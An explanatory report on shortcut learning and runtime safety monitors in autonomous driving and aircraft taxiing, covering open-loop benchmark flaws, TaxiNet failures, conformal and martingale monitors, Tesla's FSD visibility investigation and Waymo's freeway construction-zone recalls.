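A recorded test compares a planner's intended path with the path the human driver took, usually over the next few seconds. The planner never controls the car. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a small network trained without cameras, using only the car's speed, acceleration and turning angle, and a command such as "turn left". The researchers compared it with UniAD and VAD, two well-known planners that use cameras, on the popular nuScenes recordings.

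| Planner | Average distance from the human's path | Paths that hit something | Paths that cross the kerb |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cameras | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| VAD with blank images | 0.46 m | 0.54% | 3.71% |
| VAD with the speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% | 2.83% |

(UniAD and VAD also received the car's own motion.)

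The network without cameras did about as well as the others on the two usual measures. It did worse on kerb crossings, which Li and colleagues added as a measure because the usual ones hardly penalise leaving the road. Halving the speed given to VAD changed its planned path much more than blanking its images did, which is direct evidence that VAD relied heavily on its own motion. The cameras still made some difference, since the collision rate rose by more than half without them.

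One reason for these results is that nearly 74% of the nuScenes data shows cars driving straight ahead, when continuing at the same speed is usually right. Another is that at each moment of a recorded test, the planner starts from the human driver's position and speed. If the human has seen a pedestrian and begun to brake, a planner can score well by predicting that the car will keep slowing down. In an interactive test, the car's speed comes from the planner's own earlier decisions, so a planner that has missed the pedestrian can't infer from the speed that anyone is there.

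The problem persists in recent work. *CausalVAD* (2026) reports that a small version of VAD was still highly sensitive to errors in the speed it received, and proposes a training method to reduce this. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) concludes that a low error on recorded drives is weak evidence that a planner has used the scene. Some newer planners include language models and do better in interactive tests, but according to *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026), it is unclear whether they reason about causes or have learned new shortcuts from language.

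In *Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026), researchers connected with Bosch tested whether newer benchmarks have closed the gap. They replaced a strong planner's view of the current scene with stored impressions from earlier drives past the same place, which showed the road layout but not the traffic or the state of the lights. The planner still received its own speed and a driving command.

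| Benchmark | Cameras | Stored impressions | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NAVSIM, first version | 93.7 | 91.1 | 72.9 |
| Bench2Drive | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| RealEngine safety test | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| HUGSIM | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

(Scores are out of 100, but they measure different things on each benchmark.)

On NAVSIM, the planner scored almost as well without seeing the traffic. This benchmark simulates only four seconds of driving from a recorded starting point, and the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. Löwens and colleagues examined cases where the planner stopped correctly at a red light or crossing, and in most of them the car was already braking at the start. On Bench2Drive, which is fully interactive, every route starts with the car standing still, so its initial speed provides no information about what to do next. Without seeing the traffic, the planner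 scored much lower there, and also in RealEngine's safety test, which inserts extra vehicles.

Even an interactive test can be easy to pass without camera input. HUGSIM's routes are mostly straight, and the planner lost little performance there. These results show that a planner can do well on a benchmark without using cameras, but they don't show that planners with cameras ignore them. To rule out the shortcut, a developer needs a test in which the planner controls the car and other road users act in ways that can't be predicted from the car's speed and the road layout.

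### Steering towards the next route point

One driving shortcut often helps when the model is in control. Many models in the CARLA simulator receive the route as a series of points in the middle of the lane, about 30 metres apart on average. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger found in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) that models learn to steer straight at the next point, because the expert's path in the training data always passes through it.

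Small steering errors are usually a problem for imitation models because they build up until the car is somewhere the expert never went. The route points correct these errors. When Jaeger and colleagues forced a car out of its lane, its planned path led towards the nearest route point, and so back to the lane. They also trained one version of a model with route points and another with only simple commands, such as "turn right". The version with route points completed 84% of its routes on average and never strayed from them, while the other completed 56% and strayed 0.86 times per kilometre.

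The shortcut of steering toward the next route point still works in deployment because the model's driving doesn't move the points. By contrast, the brake light and the car's speed both depend on what the model has just done, and the survival of asthmatic patients depends on what the hospital does with the prediction. A cue's past match with the right answer doesn't justify relying on it if acting on the model's output will change that match. Route points avoid this problem, but steering straight at a point beyond a bend cuts the corner, and Jaeger and colleagues show models driving into the oncoming lane this way.

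The route points can also hide bad driving in an interactive test. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller sometimes replaces the model's steering with an angle towards the route point. On ten routes, turning this off reduced UniAD's driving score from 53.4 to 19.8 but barely changed VAD's (52.4 to 52.5). A simple program that ignored its sensors and drove towards the points at a constant speed scored 48.6. The benchmark's comfort score had a related fault. It mostly measured how long a car stood still, so it rewarded models that got stuck.

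The benchmark also spaced the points differently. UniAD and VAD were trained with a point about 5 metres ahead, but the benchmark placed it roughly ten times farther away and moved it in jumps. With the standard controller's steering turned off, restoring the closer spacing raised UniAD's score from 19.8 to 26.1 and VAD's from 52.5 to 59.3.

Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, found that a newer model could not plan a sensible path when a point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout. When the point was in the next lane, the model steered sharply towards it regardless of the traffic. To weaken the shortcut, they changed how the network uses the points and gave it three at a time, which raised its score on long routes from 34 to 42 and on Bench2Drive from 85 to 89. Most kinds of error became less frequent, but the car strayed from its route more often because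 it no longer steered sharply back to the points.

A developer could instead keep the shortcut and restrict where the model drives. The map shows the distance to the next point and the bends before it, so software could check these in advance and slow the car or hand over control where the points are too sparse. A wrongly placed point would be harder to catch, because the software would need to compare the map with the camera images. None of these studies tested such a check.

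## A camera-guided aircraft that brakes when its monitor objects

Researchers have tested automatic stopping on simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Much of this work uses TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that helps an aircraft follow the runway's centreline. The network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the line, and the angle between its heading and the line. A conventional program then uses these two numbers to steer.

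Nearly all the evidence comes from X-Plane, a realistic flight simulator. Research teams have also trained their own versions of the network, so a fault in one may be absent from another. The task is still used as a test case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), which compares software for proving how networks behave, includes a controller that taxis an aircraft using images.

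### How often the original network lost the line

Boeing required TaxiNet to keep the aircraft within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, searched for conditions in which TaxiNet would fail. Their software varied the aircraft's starting position and angle, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day, then simulated 30 seconds of taxiing. Because the aircraft could start up to 8 metres from the line, they gave it ten seconds to get within 1.5 metres and required it to stay there afterwards.

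The aircraft met this requirement in only 55% of more than 4,000 runs, and it left the runway in 9%. The researchers then reran the failures using the aircraft's true position instead of the network's estimates. Every rerun succeeded, so the network had caused the failures, not the steering program.

The network did well in the late morning and badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also failed about 1,450 metres along the runway, where a second runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines. On sunny afternoons its performance fluctuated irregularly, although the runway was bright and clear. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the camera's image shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

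### Sensitivity to a condition and reliance on a cue

The failures in dim light and at the crossing show only that the network is sensitive to those conditions. A network that uses the centreline as intended will also fail where it can't see the line.

The shadow test provides stronger evidence because it changed only the shadow in the image and kept the aircraft's position fixed. It shows that the shadow caused errors, but not that the network had learned to use the shadow as a cue. At a given time of day, the shadow's angle in the image depends on the aircraft's heading, so a network trained mostly at that time could use it as a shortcut. But the shadow might instead make the line on the runway harder to find. To distinguish these explanations, someone would have to rotate the shadow while keeping the aircraft still, and check whether the heading estimate changed with it.

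A study of another version of the network gives better evidence of a wrong cue. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) mapped the starting positions from which the aircraft would end up at least 10 metres from the line. From one of these positions, in morning light, the aircraft steered towards a painted marking at the side of the runway and then off the edge. When they covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft taxied correctly from the same position. It also succeeded at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Brightening the marking in the night image made the position estimate worse.

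This suggests that the network relied partly on bright painted stripes in general. In most of its training images, the most prominent stripe was probably the centreline, which would make this a shortcut. The evidence comes from one spot on one simulated runway, but such failures are easy to miss, since finding one with random simulations took an average of 145 runs.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues retrained TaxiNet on the same number of images as before, but from a deliberately wide range of conditions.

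| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boeing's original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| Conditions chosen at random | 82% | 3.9% |
| Conditions spread evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Retraining on varied conditions made performance consistent throughout the day and in every type of cloud. The crossing was harder to fix. After retraining with extra images of it, the aircraft rarely left the runway but still typically strayed several metres from the line. It also did worse on the rest of the runway than it did with the other retrained versions. In another experiment, the researchers continued training the network trained on random conditions, this time with added images of the crossing, and its success rate fell from 82% to 73%.

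Fremont and colleagues call a 14% failure rate "clearly not good enough" for a safety-critical system, and describe TaxiNet as a simple prototype that nobody intended to deploy. Retraining also addresses only the failures someone has found, so a network that may fail in unexpected conditions needs something else to take over when it does.

### Always keeping a way to stop

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed such a fallback in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Their study tests a safeguard and does not document a shortcut. They trained a network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, then exposed it to rain, snow and darkness. In one set of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, and without the fallback every aircraft left the runway.

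MPC stands for model predictive control, in which a planner repeatedly plans a short way ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. The fallback works as follows:

1. The developer chooses how much error in the network's estimates the planner must tolerate. Here it was 1.3 metres in position and 7 degrees in heading. Any larger error counts as a perception fault.
2. At each step, the planner makes two plans. The normal plan follows the centreline using the network's estimates. The fallback plan brakes to a stop using only the measured speed, which doesn't depend on the camera.
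3. Both plans must begin with the same action, and the fallback must keep the aircraft on the runway for any error within the tolerance.
4. Meanwhile, a monitor scores how unfamiliar the camera image looks.
5. If the score passes a threshold, the aircraft follows the fallback plan from the previous step and stays stopped.

The third step means the aircraft never takes an action that would leave it without a safe way to stop. Suppose the aircraft brakes in a straight line over 20 metres. A heading error of 7 degrees would carry it about 2.4 metres sideways, and its position estimate could already be wrong by 1.3 metres. The aircraft must stay within 6 metres of the centreline, so the planner has to keep the aircraft's estimated position within about 2.3 metres of it. If the developer chose a larger error tolerance, the planner would have to be more cautious, while a smaller one would lead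 to more stops.

Sinha and colleagues prove that the aircraft stays on the runway if it has a safe fallback at the start and the monitor raises the alarm no later than the first perception fault. The remaining problem is to make the monitor reliable enough.

### Setting the alarm threshold

The monitor uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The researchers trained it on the same clear-morning images as the main network, so it tends to rebuild unfamiliar images badly, and its error serves as the score. A high score doesn't prove that the position estimate is wrong, so they set the threshold with conformal prediction, a method that works even if the score predicts those errors poorly. A poor score will, however, cause more false alarms.

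They recorded 100 runs in which the simulator supplied the aircraft's true position. Each run continued until the first perception fault, when the aircraft braked, or until time ran out. The scores at each fault show how unfamiliar an image looks when the network begins to fail.

Suppose that 79 of the 100 runs had a fault, and the developer accepts a 5% chance of missing one. The method would set the alarm threshold at about the third-lowest of the 79 scores. If a new fault comes from the same mix of conditions, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 80 positions below, between or above the old ones. Three positions are below the threshold, so the chance of a miss is 3 in 80, or 3.75%.

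The method needs at least 20 runs with faults for a 5% limit and at least 1,000 for a 0.1% limit. An aviation authority would probably want a risk much lower than 0.1%, which would be hard to establish from recorded failures alone.

### What happened in 900 test runs

The researchers tested the system on 900 new runs with the same mix of weather and times of day. The share of faults that the monitor missed stayed within the chosen limit at every setting tested. False alarms, meaning stops in runs that never had a perception fault, were close to zero for limits as low as 5%.

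With the limit set at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. Of the aircraft that stopped, more than 80% would have failed if they had continued. The other stops were unnecessary in hindsight, but not all were false alarms, because an estimate can be wrong by more than the tolerance without the aircraft leaving the runway.

The limit is an average over all faults, so it can hide a subgroup. If snow caused 5% of the faults, the monitor could miss every one of those and still meet a 5% limit. The guarantee also assumes that faults in use resemble those in the calibration runs. In simplified form, it is

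chance of a safe run ≥ 1 − r − d

where r is the chosen risk and d measures how much the two sets of faults differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they have nothing in common. The test runs came from the same simulated conditions as the calibration runs, so d was zero. If d were 0.3 at a new airport, a 5% risk setting would guarantee only a 65% chance of a safe run. The actual chance might be much higher, but the airport would have no good way to measure d in advance.

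This assumption matters most for shortcuts. A side marking misled Chakraborty and Bansal's aircraft in the morning, the time of day that Sinha and colleagues' autoencoder handled best. Nobody has tested that aircraft with this monitor, but the autoencoder might rebuild such an image well and give it a low score, even as the aircraft steered towards the wrong stripe. If the calibration runs included enough of these failures, the method would lower the threshold to catch them, but the aircraft would then also stop for many ordinary images. If the runs included none, the monitor could miss the failure.

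### Whether the alarm comes in time

Sinha and colleagues' monitor checks images during a run, so it can stop the aircraft before it leaves the runway. Other monitors look for changes from one run to the next, like hospital monitors that compare batches of scans. They are useful only if enough runs take place between the first sign of change and the first accident.

Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, trained a small network to guess which of two images is more recent. If nothing has changed, it can be right only half the time on average. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplying it by about 1.46 after each correct guess and 0.54 after each wrong one. These factors average to 1, so without a change the score has no tendency to rise (it is a martingale). The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 100, which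 has at most a 1% chance of ever happening if conditions stay the same.

In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) ran several of these monitors together to identify the cause of a change. One compared camera images, and another compared the aircraft's position and heading errors. Noise in the images set off the first monitor sooner, while a move to a new airport set off the second sooner.

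| Change | Average time to alarm | When aircraft fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Daylight fading into night | 14 runs, at 5:12 pm | From about 6:20 pm |
| Camera knocked askew | 22 runs | Consistently after the knock |
| Noisy camera images | 15 runs | Possibly within 45 runs |
| New airport | 22 runs | Possibly within 45 runs |

(The first two rows are from Luo and colleagues and the others from Hindy and colleagues.)

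At dusk, the alarm came 68 minutes before the aircraft began to fail. An older martingale method raised its alarm at 7:25 pm on average, more than an hour too late, and raised no alarm in 34 of 100 trials.

The 68 minutes depended on heavy traffic. The simulated evening had 361 runs in five hours, or more than one a minute. The score takes at least 13 correct guesses in a row to reach 100, so at an airport with ten runs an hour, the alarm could not sound before about 6:18 pm, two minutes before the failures began. The camera example is worse, because the change is sudden. If every aircraft relied on a camera with the same fault, about 20 could have left the runway before the alarm.

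These monitors are better suited to deciding whether to keep using the network and what to repair. After the noise appeared, replacing the camera brought the average squared error back to 0.175, close to the original 0.17. The error was 0.549 after general retraining and 0.885 with no action. In simulations of 1,000 runs, targeted repairs prevented every crash, while a fixed maintenance schedule still allowed three to six on average. Hindy and colleagues say that a sudden danger needs an immediate fallback within the run, which Sinha and colleagues' system provides.

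### Stopping on the ground and in the air

Taxiing suits the conditional use of an imperfect model because a stopped aircraft can't run off the runway and can stay stopped without the camera. The planner makes sure the aircraft can always stop in time, and an unnecessary stop usually does much less harm than an accident. Under these conditions, a developer doesn't need to know every cue the network uses, as long as the monitor detects the resulting errors.

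Unnecessary stops still cause problems. Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), a presentation on a similar taxiing system, lists reducing unnecessary stops on the runway among its safety requirements. Another aircraft may be about to land there, a danger that Sinha and colleagues' simulation leaves out. Their system also can't return to normal operation after an alarm, so someone would have to move the aircraft.

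Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied this trade-off with a simulated ground robot in place of the aircraft. Their network gives a set of positions where the robot might be, and a "shield" allows only actions that are safe for all of them. If the set is large, there may be no such action, and the robot gets stuck. When the researchers required the set to contain the true position 95% of the time, the robot completed its task more often than one with an ordinary shield. At 99% and above, it left the taxiway less often but got stuck so much that it completed the task less often than the robot with the ordinary shield.

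An aeroplane in flight has no equivalent of stopping. Sinha and colleagues show how this changes the problem by simulating two cases in which a drone loses its vision. In the first, the drone is landing. It crashes if its planner assumes that vision will keep working, while the fallback-safe planner breaks off the landing and climbs away using only the speed and tilt sensors. In the second, the drone must cross a busy road, and its only safe fallback is to land. The fallback-safe planner slows down and keeps a landing on the near side possible until the drone is certain to reach the far side. A planner that looks for a landing place only after vision fails lands the drone on the road.

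These examples gave the drone a perfect monitor, so they test only the planning. Climbing away also just postpones the problem, because an aircraft eventually has to land. An aeroplane that can't rely on its camera therefore needs another way to find the runway, such as a pilot or a radio landing system, and its planner has to keep that option available throughout the approach. A late or false alarm is more dangerous during an approach than on the ground.

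### How aviation regulators treat monitors

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is using automated taxiing to decide what to require of machine learning. According to Inside Unmanned Systems, the second version of its guidance describes an experimental Boeing system that would receive clearance by radio, plan a route and taxi from the gate to the runway. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing has demonstrated machine-learning taxiing on a real Cessna as part of this work. In tests that Boeing (2025) describes, engineers sent commands from a trailer while pilots stayed on board with their hands mostly off the controls.

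EASA has since begun turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025, it opened the first stage of a two-stage proposal, starting with AI that assists people or works in a team with them (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Developers following EASA's guidance have flown a monitor that checks whether an aircraft is still within its operational design domain and flags unfamiliar inputs.

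Developers who add a safeguard still need evidence about how they built the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes a network backed by a table of every input the network is known to get wrong, with the right answer for each. The table corrects those errors however poor the network is, but the design still has to fit the "W-shaped" development process that EASA requires, in which developers check the training data and the trained network as well as the finished system. Such a table suits networks that compress a fixed set of data, but it wouldn't work for a wing camera because nobody could list every image the camera might take.

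When software is too complex to verify fully, aviation engineers have an established practice of surrounding it with simpler parts that they can verify. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* describes a taxiing demonstration based on ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for keeping complex systems within set bounds. The demonstration used several different monitors, and Collins Aerospace wanted them to use traditional algorithms that engineers can verify. Sinha and colleagues' autoencoder would not meet that goal, because it is itself a neural network. Collins Aerospace also asks whether engineers can build monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network they protect. That seems achievable for braking to a stop, but much harder for a monitor that judges whether a camera image can be trusted.

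## Cars on public roads: Tesla's visibility warnings and Waymo's withdrawal from freeways

Tesla's cars have crashed in poor visibility and Waymo's have driven into closed freeway lanes, but neither record proves that a driving model relied on a shortcut. The regulators investigating these incidents describe no experiment that changed one cue and kept the rest of the scene the same, as researchers did with the side markers on X-rays. A camera may miss a car in thick dust simply because the dust hides it. These systems could still contain shortcuts like those found in other learned driving models.

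The two cases are useful as tests of safeguards on public roads. Tesla uses a runtime monitor with the driver as the fallback, while Waymo restricts where its cars drive.

### Tesla's monitor and the nine crashes

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver watches the road. Tesla's cars used to sense the road ahead with both cameras and radar, but in mid-2021 the company began moving to cameras alone. It developed a degradation detection system for this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when the cameras can no longer see well enough and alert the driver, who can then take over.

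The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes. By March 2026 the count had reached nine, according to *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA's summary of the investigation's first stage. One person had died and another had been injured. The investigation covers about 2.4 million cars.

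The crashes happened in glare, fog or airborne dust. NHTSA found that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, again with missing or late alerts. In each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash took place in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and started work on an improved monitor the next day. The company later estimated that this update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than saying it might have prevented them, and by Tesla's estimate the update would apparently have made no difference to the other six.

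On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead it to seek a recall. On 2 July, it sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA was still calling the problem an "alleged defect", so it had not yet decided whether the cars were defective.

Tesla maintains that the driver remains responsible and that the technology has improved. It says in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. On an earnings call in April 2025, it announced a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation caused by glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed this or in which cars. The capability may also help less with fog and dust than with glare. Glare floods the camera with light, and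 better processing might recover some of the scene, but fog and dust stop much of the light from the vehicle ahead from reaching the camera.

Nine crashes among 2.4 million cars show that the safeguard can fail in fairly common conditions, but not how often it does. Crash reports don't cover the times when the monitor worked and the driver took over, and NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have left some crashes unreported. In its July letter, NHTSA asked how often the monitor warned correctly, gave a false alarm or failed to warn when it should have, and how many miles the cars drove with FSD on. An outsider would need those figures to judge the monitor properly. NHTSA also asked how many of the training examples contained fog, glare or dust. These figures are not yet public.

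### How one cause can defeat both the model and its monitor

NHTSA has had to ask Tesla how the monitor detects poor visibility, but the monitor probably uses the same images as the driving model. FSD relies only on cameras to view the road ahead, and Tesla named two of the relevant updates "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker".

Some camera problems are easy to recognise from the image. Mud on the lens leaves a dark patch that doesn't move, and direct sun turns part of the picture white. Dust is harder to recognise. If it hides the car ahead but leaves the nearby lane markings visible, the image may look much like one of an empty road, so the driving model may not brake and the monitor may not flag a problem.

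The invented figures below show how much this can matter. They cover 1,000 occasions on which a car's cameras are impaired.

| | Dirty lens | Sudden glare | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occasions | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Monitor raises an alarm | 891 (99%) | 50 (50%) | 941 (94%) |
| Model loses the vehicle ahead | 9 (1%) | 50 (50%) | 59 (6%) |
| Model loses it and there is no alarm | 0 | 25 | 25 |

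A developer who looked only at the last column might reason that the monitor misses about 6% of problems, so it should miss 6% of the 59 dangerous ones, or three or four. The true number is 25, because the monitor is at its worst in the condition that most often defeats the model. (Within each condition, the figures assume that the two fail independently. If dense glare defeated both at once, the number could be as high as 50.)

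A second kind of sensor can break this link. Radar waves pass through fog and dust that block visible light, so radar might detect an object that the cameras miss, and the disagreement would be a warning. Radar also makes errors, such as mistaking a bridge for an obstacle, but it tends to make them in different places. During the investigation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA thinks it is particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone, and has asked for all the messages and test results behind it. NHTSA's letter doesn't describe the document's argument.

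A monitor can still be useful when it shares a camera with the model it checks. Like Tesla's, Sinha and colleagues' aircraft monitor relied on the camera, but the aircraft's emergency stop did not. Tesla's fallback depends on the driver noticing the alert and understanding it in time.

### How much warning a driver needs

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h towards a stationary vehicle. An attentive driver might take 1.5 seconds to react, during which the car covers 42 metres. Hard braking on a dry road takes about another 55 metres. The driver needs the alert at least 97 metres before the obstacle, or 3.5 seconds before the car would reach it. A driver who has looked away and takes 3 seconds to react needs the alert 5 seconds ahead. If the alert comes one second ahead, the car hits the obstacle at full speed before either driver brakes.

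The monitor's own delays use up some of that time. NHTSA asked Tesla how long the monitor takes to recognise an obscured view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert FSD switches off. A monitor could eventually detect every impaired view and still be useless if its alarms came at the moment of impact, so a measure of its accuracy must count only the alarms that come in time.

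In fog that limits visibility to 80 metres, even if a monitor alerts the driver instantly to a stopped vehicle, the warning comes too late, because the car needs 97 metres to stop at this speed. The system has to react to the fog itself, either by handing over control earlier or by slowing down. At 60 km/h, the same attentive driver can stop in about 45 metres.

An alert alone leaves the car at whatever speed and distance from obstacles it had when the cameras failed, and the driver has to avoid a collision from there. The planner for the taxiing aircraft, by contrast, always kept a safe stop available.

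### Drivers who may not know they are the fallback

A human driver has one advantage over the monitor because the driver can see the road without the cameras. The driver can notice fog without an alert and could switch FSD off before the cameras fail. But the driver can't tell from seeing fog how much of it the cameras can handle, and low sun can dazzle the driver and the cameras at the same time.

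The driver also has to know that they may need to intervene. NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. In 2024 Tesla changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. On its face, the change makes a late alert easier to miss. Tesla may have had a sensible reason for it, since drivers learn to ignore alarms that sound too often. NHTSA has asked for the reason and for any tests of how the change affects safety.

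NHTSA also collected 15 examples of how Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, describe the system in public. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post about its trouble with fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a user asked if a new version allowed texting while driving, Musk said it did, depending on the surrounding traffic. NHTSA asked whether each statement is accurate and whether it implies that the system is more capable than it is.

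These statements matter to the safeguard because the driver is part of it. Even the German radiologists, whose only task was to read the scans, spent less time on scans that the software had tagged as normal. A driver who has covered thousands of uneventful miles, and has read that the car can handle everything, has less reason to keep watching. If that driver needs 5 seconds to respond instead of 3.5, a monitor that was just fast enough becomes too slow, even though its software hasn't changed.

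### What Waymo declares

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, carries passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, so it can't rely on a driver to take over. Much of the case for its safety depends on the operational design domain, the declared conditions in which the system may drive. In California, the manufacturer states the domain when it applies for a permit, and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) grants the permit if it is satisfied that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. The manufacturer needs the DMV's approval again before it extends the area, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026).

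Waymo's *Advice Letter Summary Form* (2026) sets out the domain that the DMV approved in November 2025:

| Condition | Waymo's domain in California |
| --- | --- |
| Roads | All types, including freeways, city streets, rural roads and car parks |
| Speed | All speed limits |
| Weather | All rain and fog, but no widespread snow or ice on the road |
| Time | Day and night |
| Area | Mapped parts of Northern and Southern California |

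This domain is broad. It firmly excludes only snowy or icy roads and places outside the mapped area, and its description does not mention construction zones. Waymo can narrow it at any time without asking permission, for instance by keeping its cars off certain roads at certain hours. If a car meets conditions outside its limits, it is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping somewhere reasonably safe. Waymo also says its cars tend to drive more slowly as fog thickens or rain gets heavier, which makes up for some of the stopping distance lost when an alert comes late.

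Waymo's permitted domain included freeways well before the public could take freeway trips in its cars. Waymo began offering these trips in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles in November 2025, according to Fox News.

### Thirteen entries into construction zones

Five months later, on 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs announcing that a ramp was closed and into a planned freeway construction zone. Waymo cars did the same five more times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day.

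These details come from Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The company said the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause would be a planning fault, which better cameras would not fix. A car might recognise the cones and still drive between them because its software rated something in the next lane as more dangerous.

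Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, said it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged (The Washington Times, 2026). If the car was behaving erratically before it entered the closed lane, a monitor might have been able to detect this and slow it down.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall 3,871 vehicles with its fifth-generation driving system. In the United States a recall formally obliges a manufacturer to correct a safety defect, which it can do with a software update. Waymo owns all the cars, so it had no customers to notify. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) records that Waymo restricted freeway driving until the update was ready. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* notes that nobody had reported any injuries or deaths.

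The number of entries overstates the number of separate mistakes. Five happened in one city on one day and seven in one region on another day, so several cars probably met the same closure. Cars that run the same software will tend to make the same error in the same place, whereas human drivers would differ. But if staff learn within minutes that one car has entered a closed lane, they can route the rest of the fleet around that lane.

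### Back on the freeway, and off again

Waymo began updating its cars on 16 June, started to resume freeway driving on 25 June and had updated every car by 29 June, according to the amended recall report that NHTSA published in July. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car if it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures and let remote staff do more to help a car that had entered one.

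Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. The recall documents list eight entries between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo had issued another update on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three cars then drove into lanes marked off with cones, according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

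Press accounts give different dates for those last three entries, which took place on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* gives 5 November. If that date were right, the cars would not yet have had the update, and their entries would not show whether it worked. The recall filing's date of 9 November is more likely to be right, and it fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, an article of 17 November that places the incident in the previous week.

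In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways from 11 November and made the order public on the 17th. It called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering active construction zones. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the DMV found this was happening despite the earlier restrictions and corrections. Waymo then also stopped freeway trips in its other markets, where the DMV has no authority.

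On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over intersections where a person directs traffic. The second followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's signal and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for this fault on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for the closed lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

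Each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, according to Rivers's account of the documents. Wilkins's figure of "over 4,400" is consistent with this. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871, which is the figure from the June recall. The two new recalls appear to cover the same cars, the whole driverless fleet, so adding them together would count every car twice.

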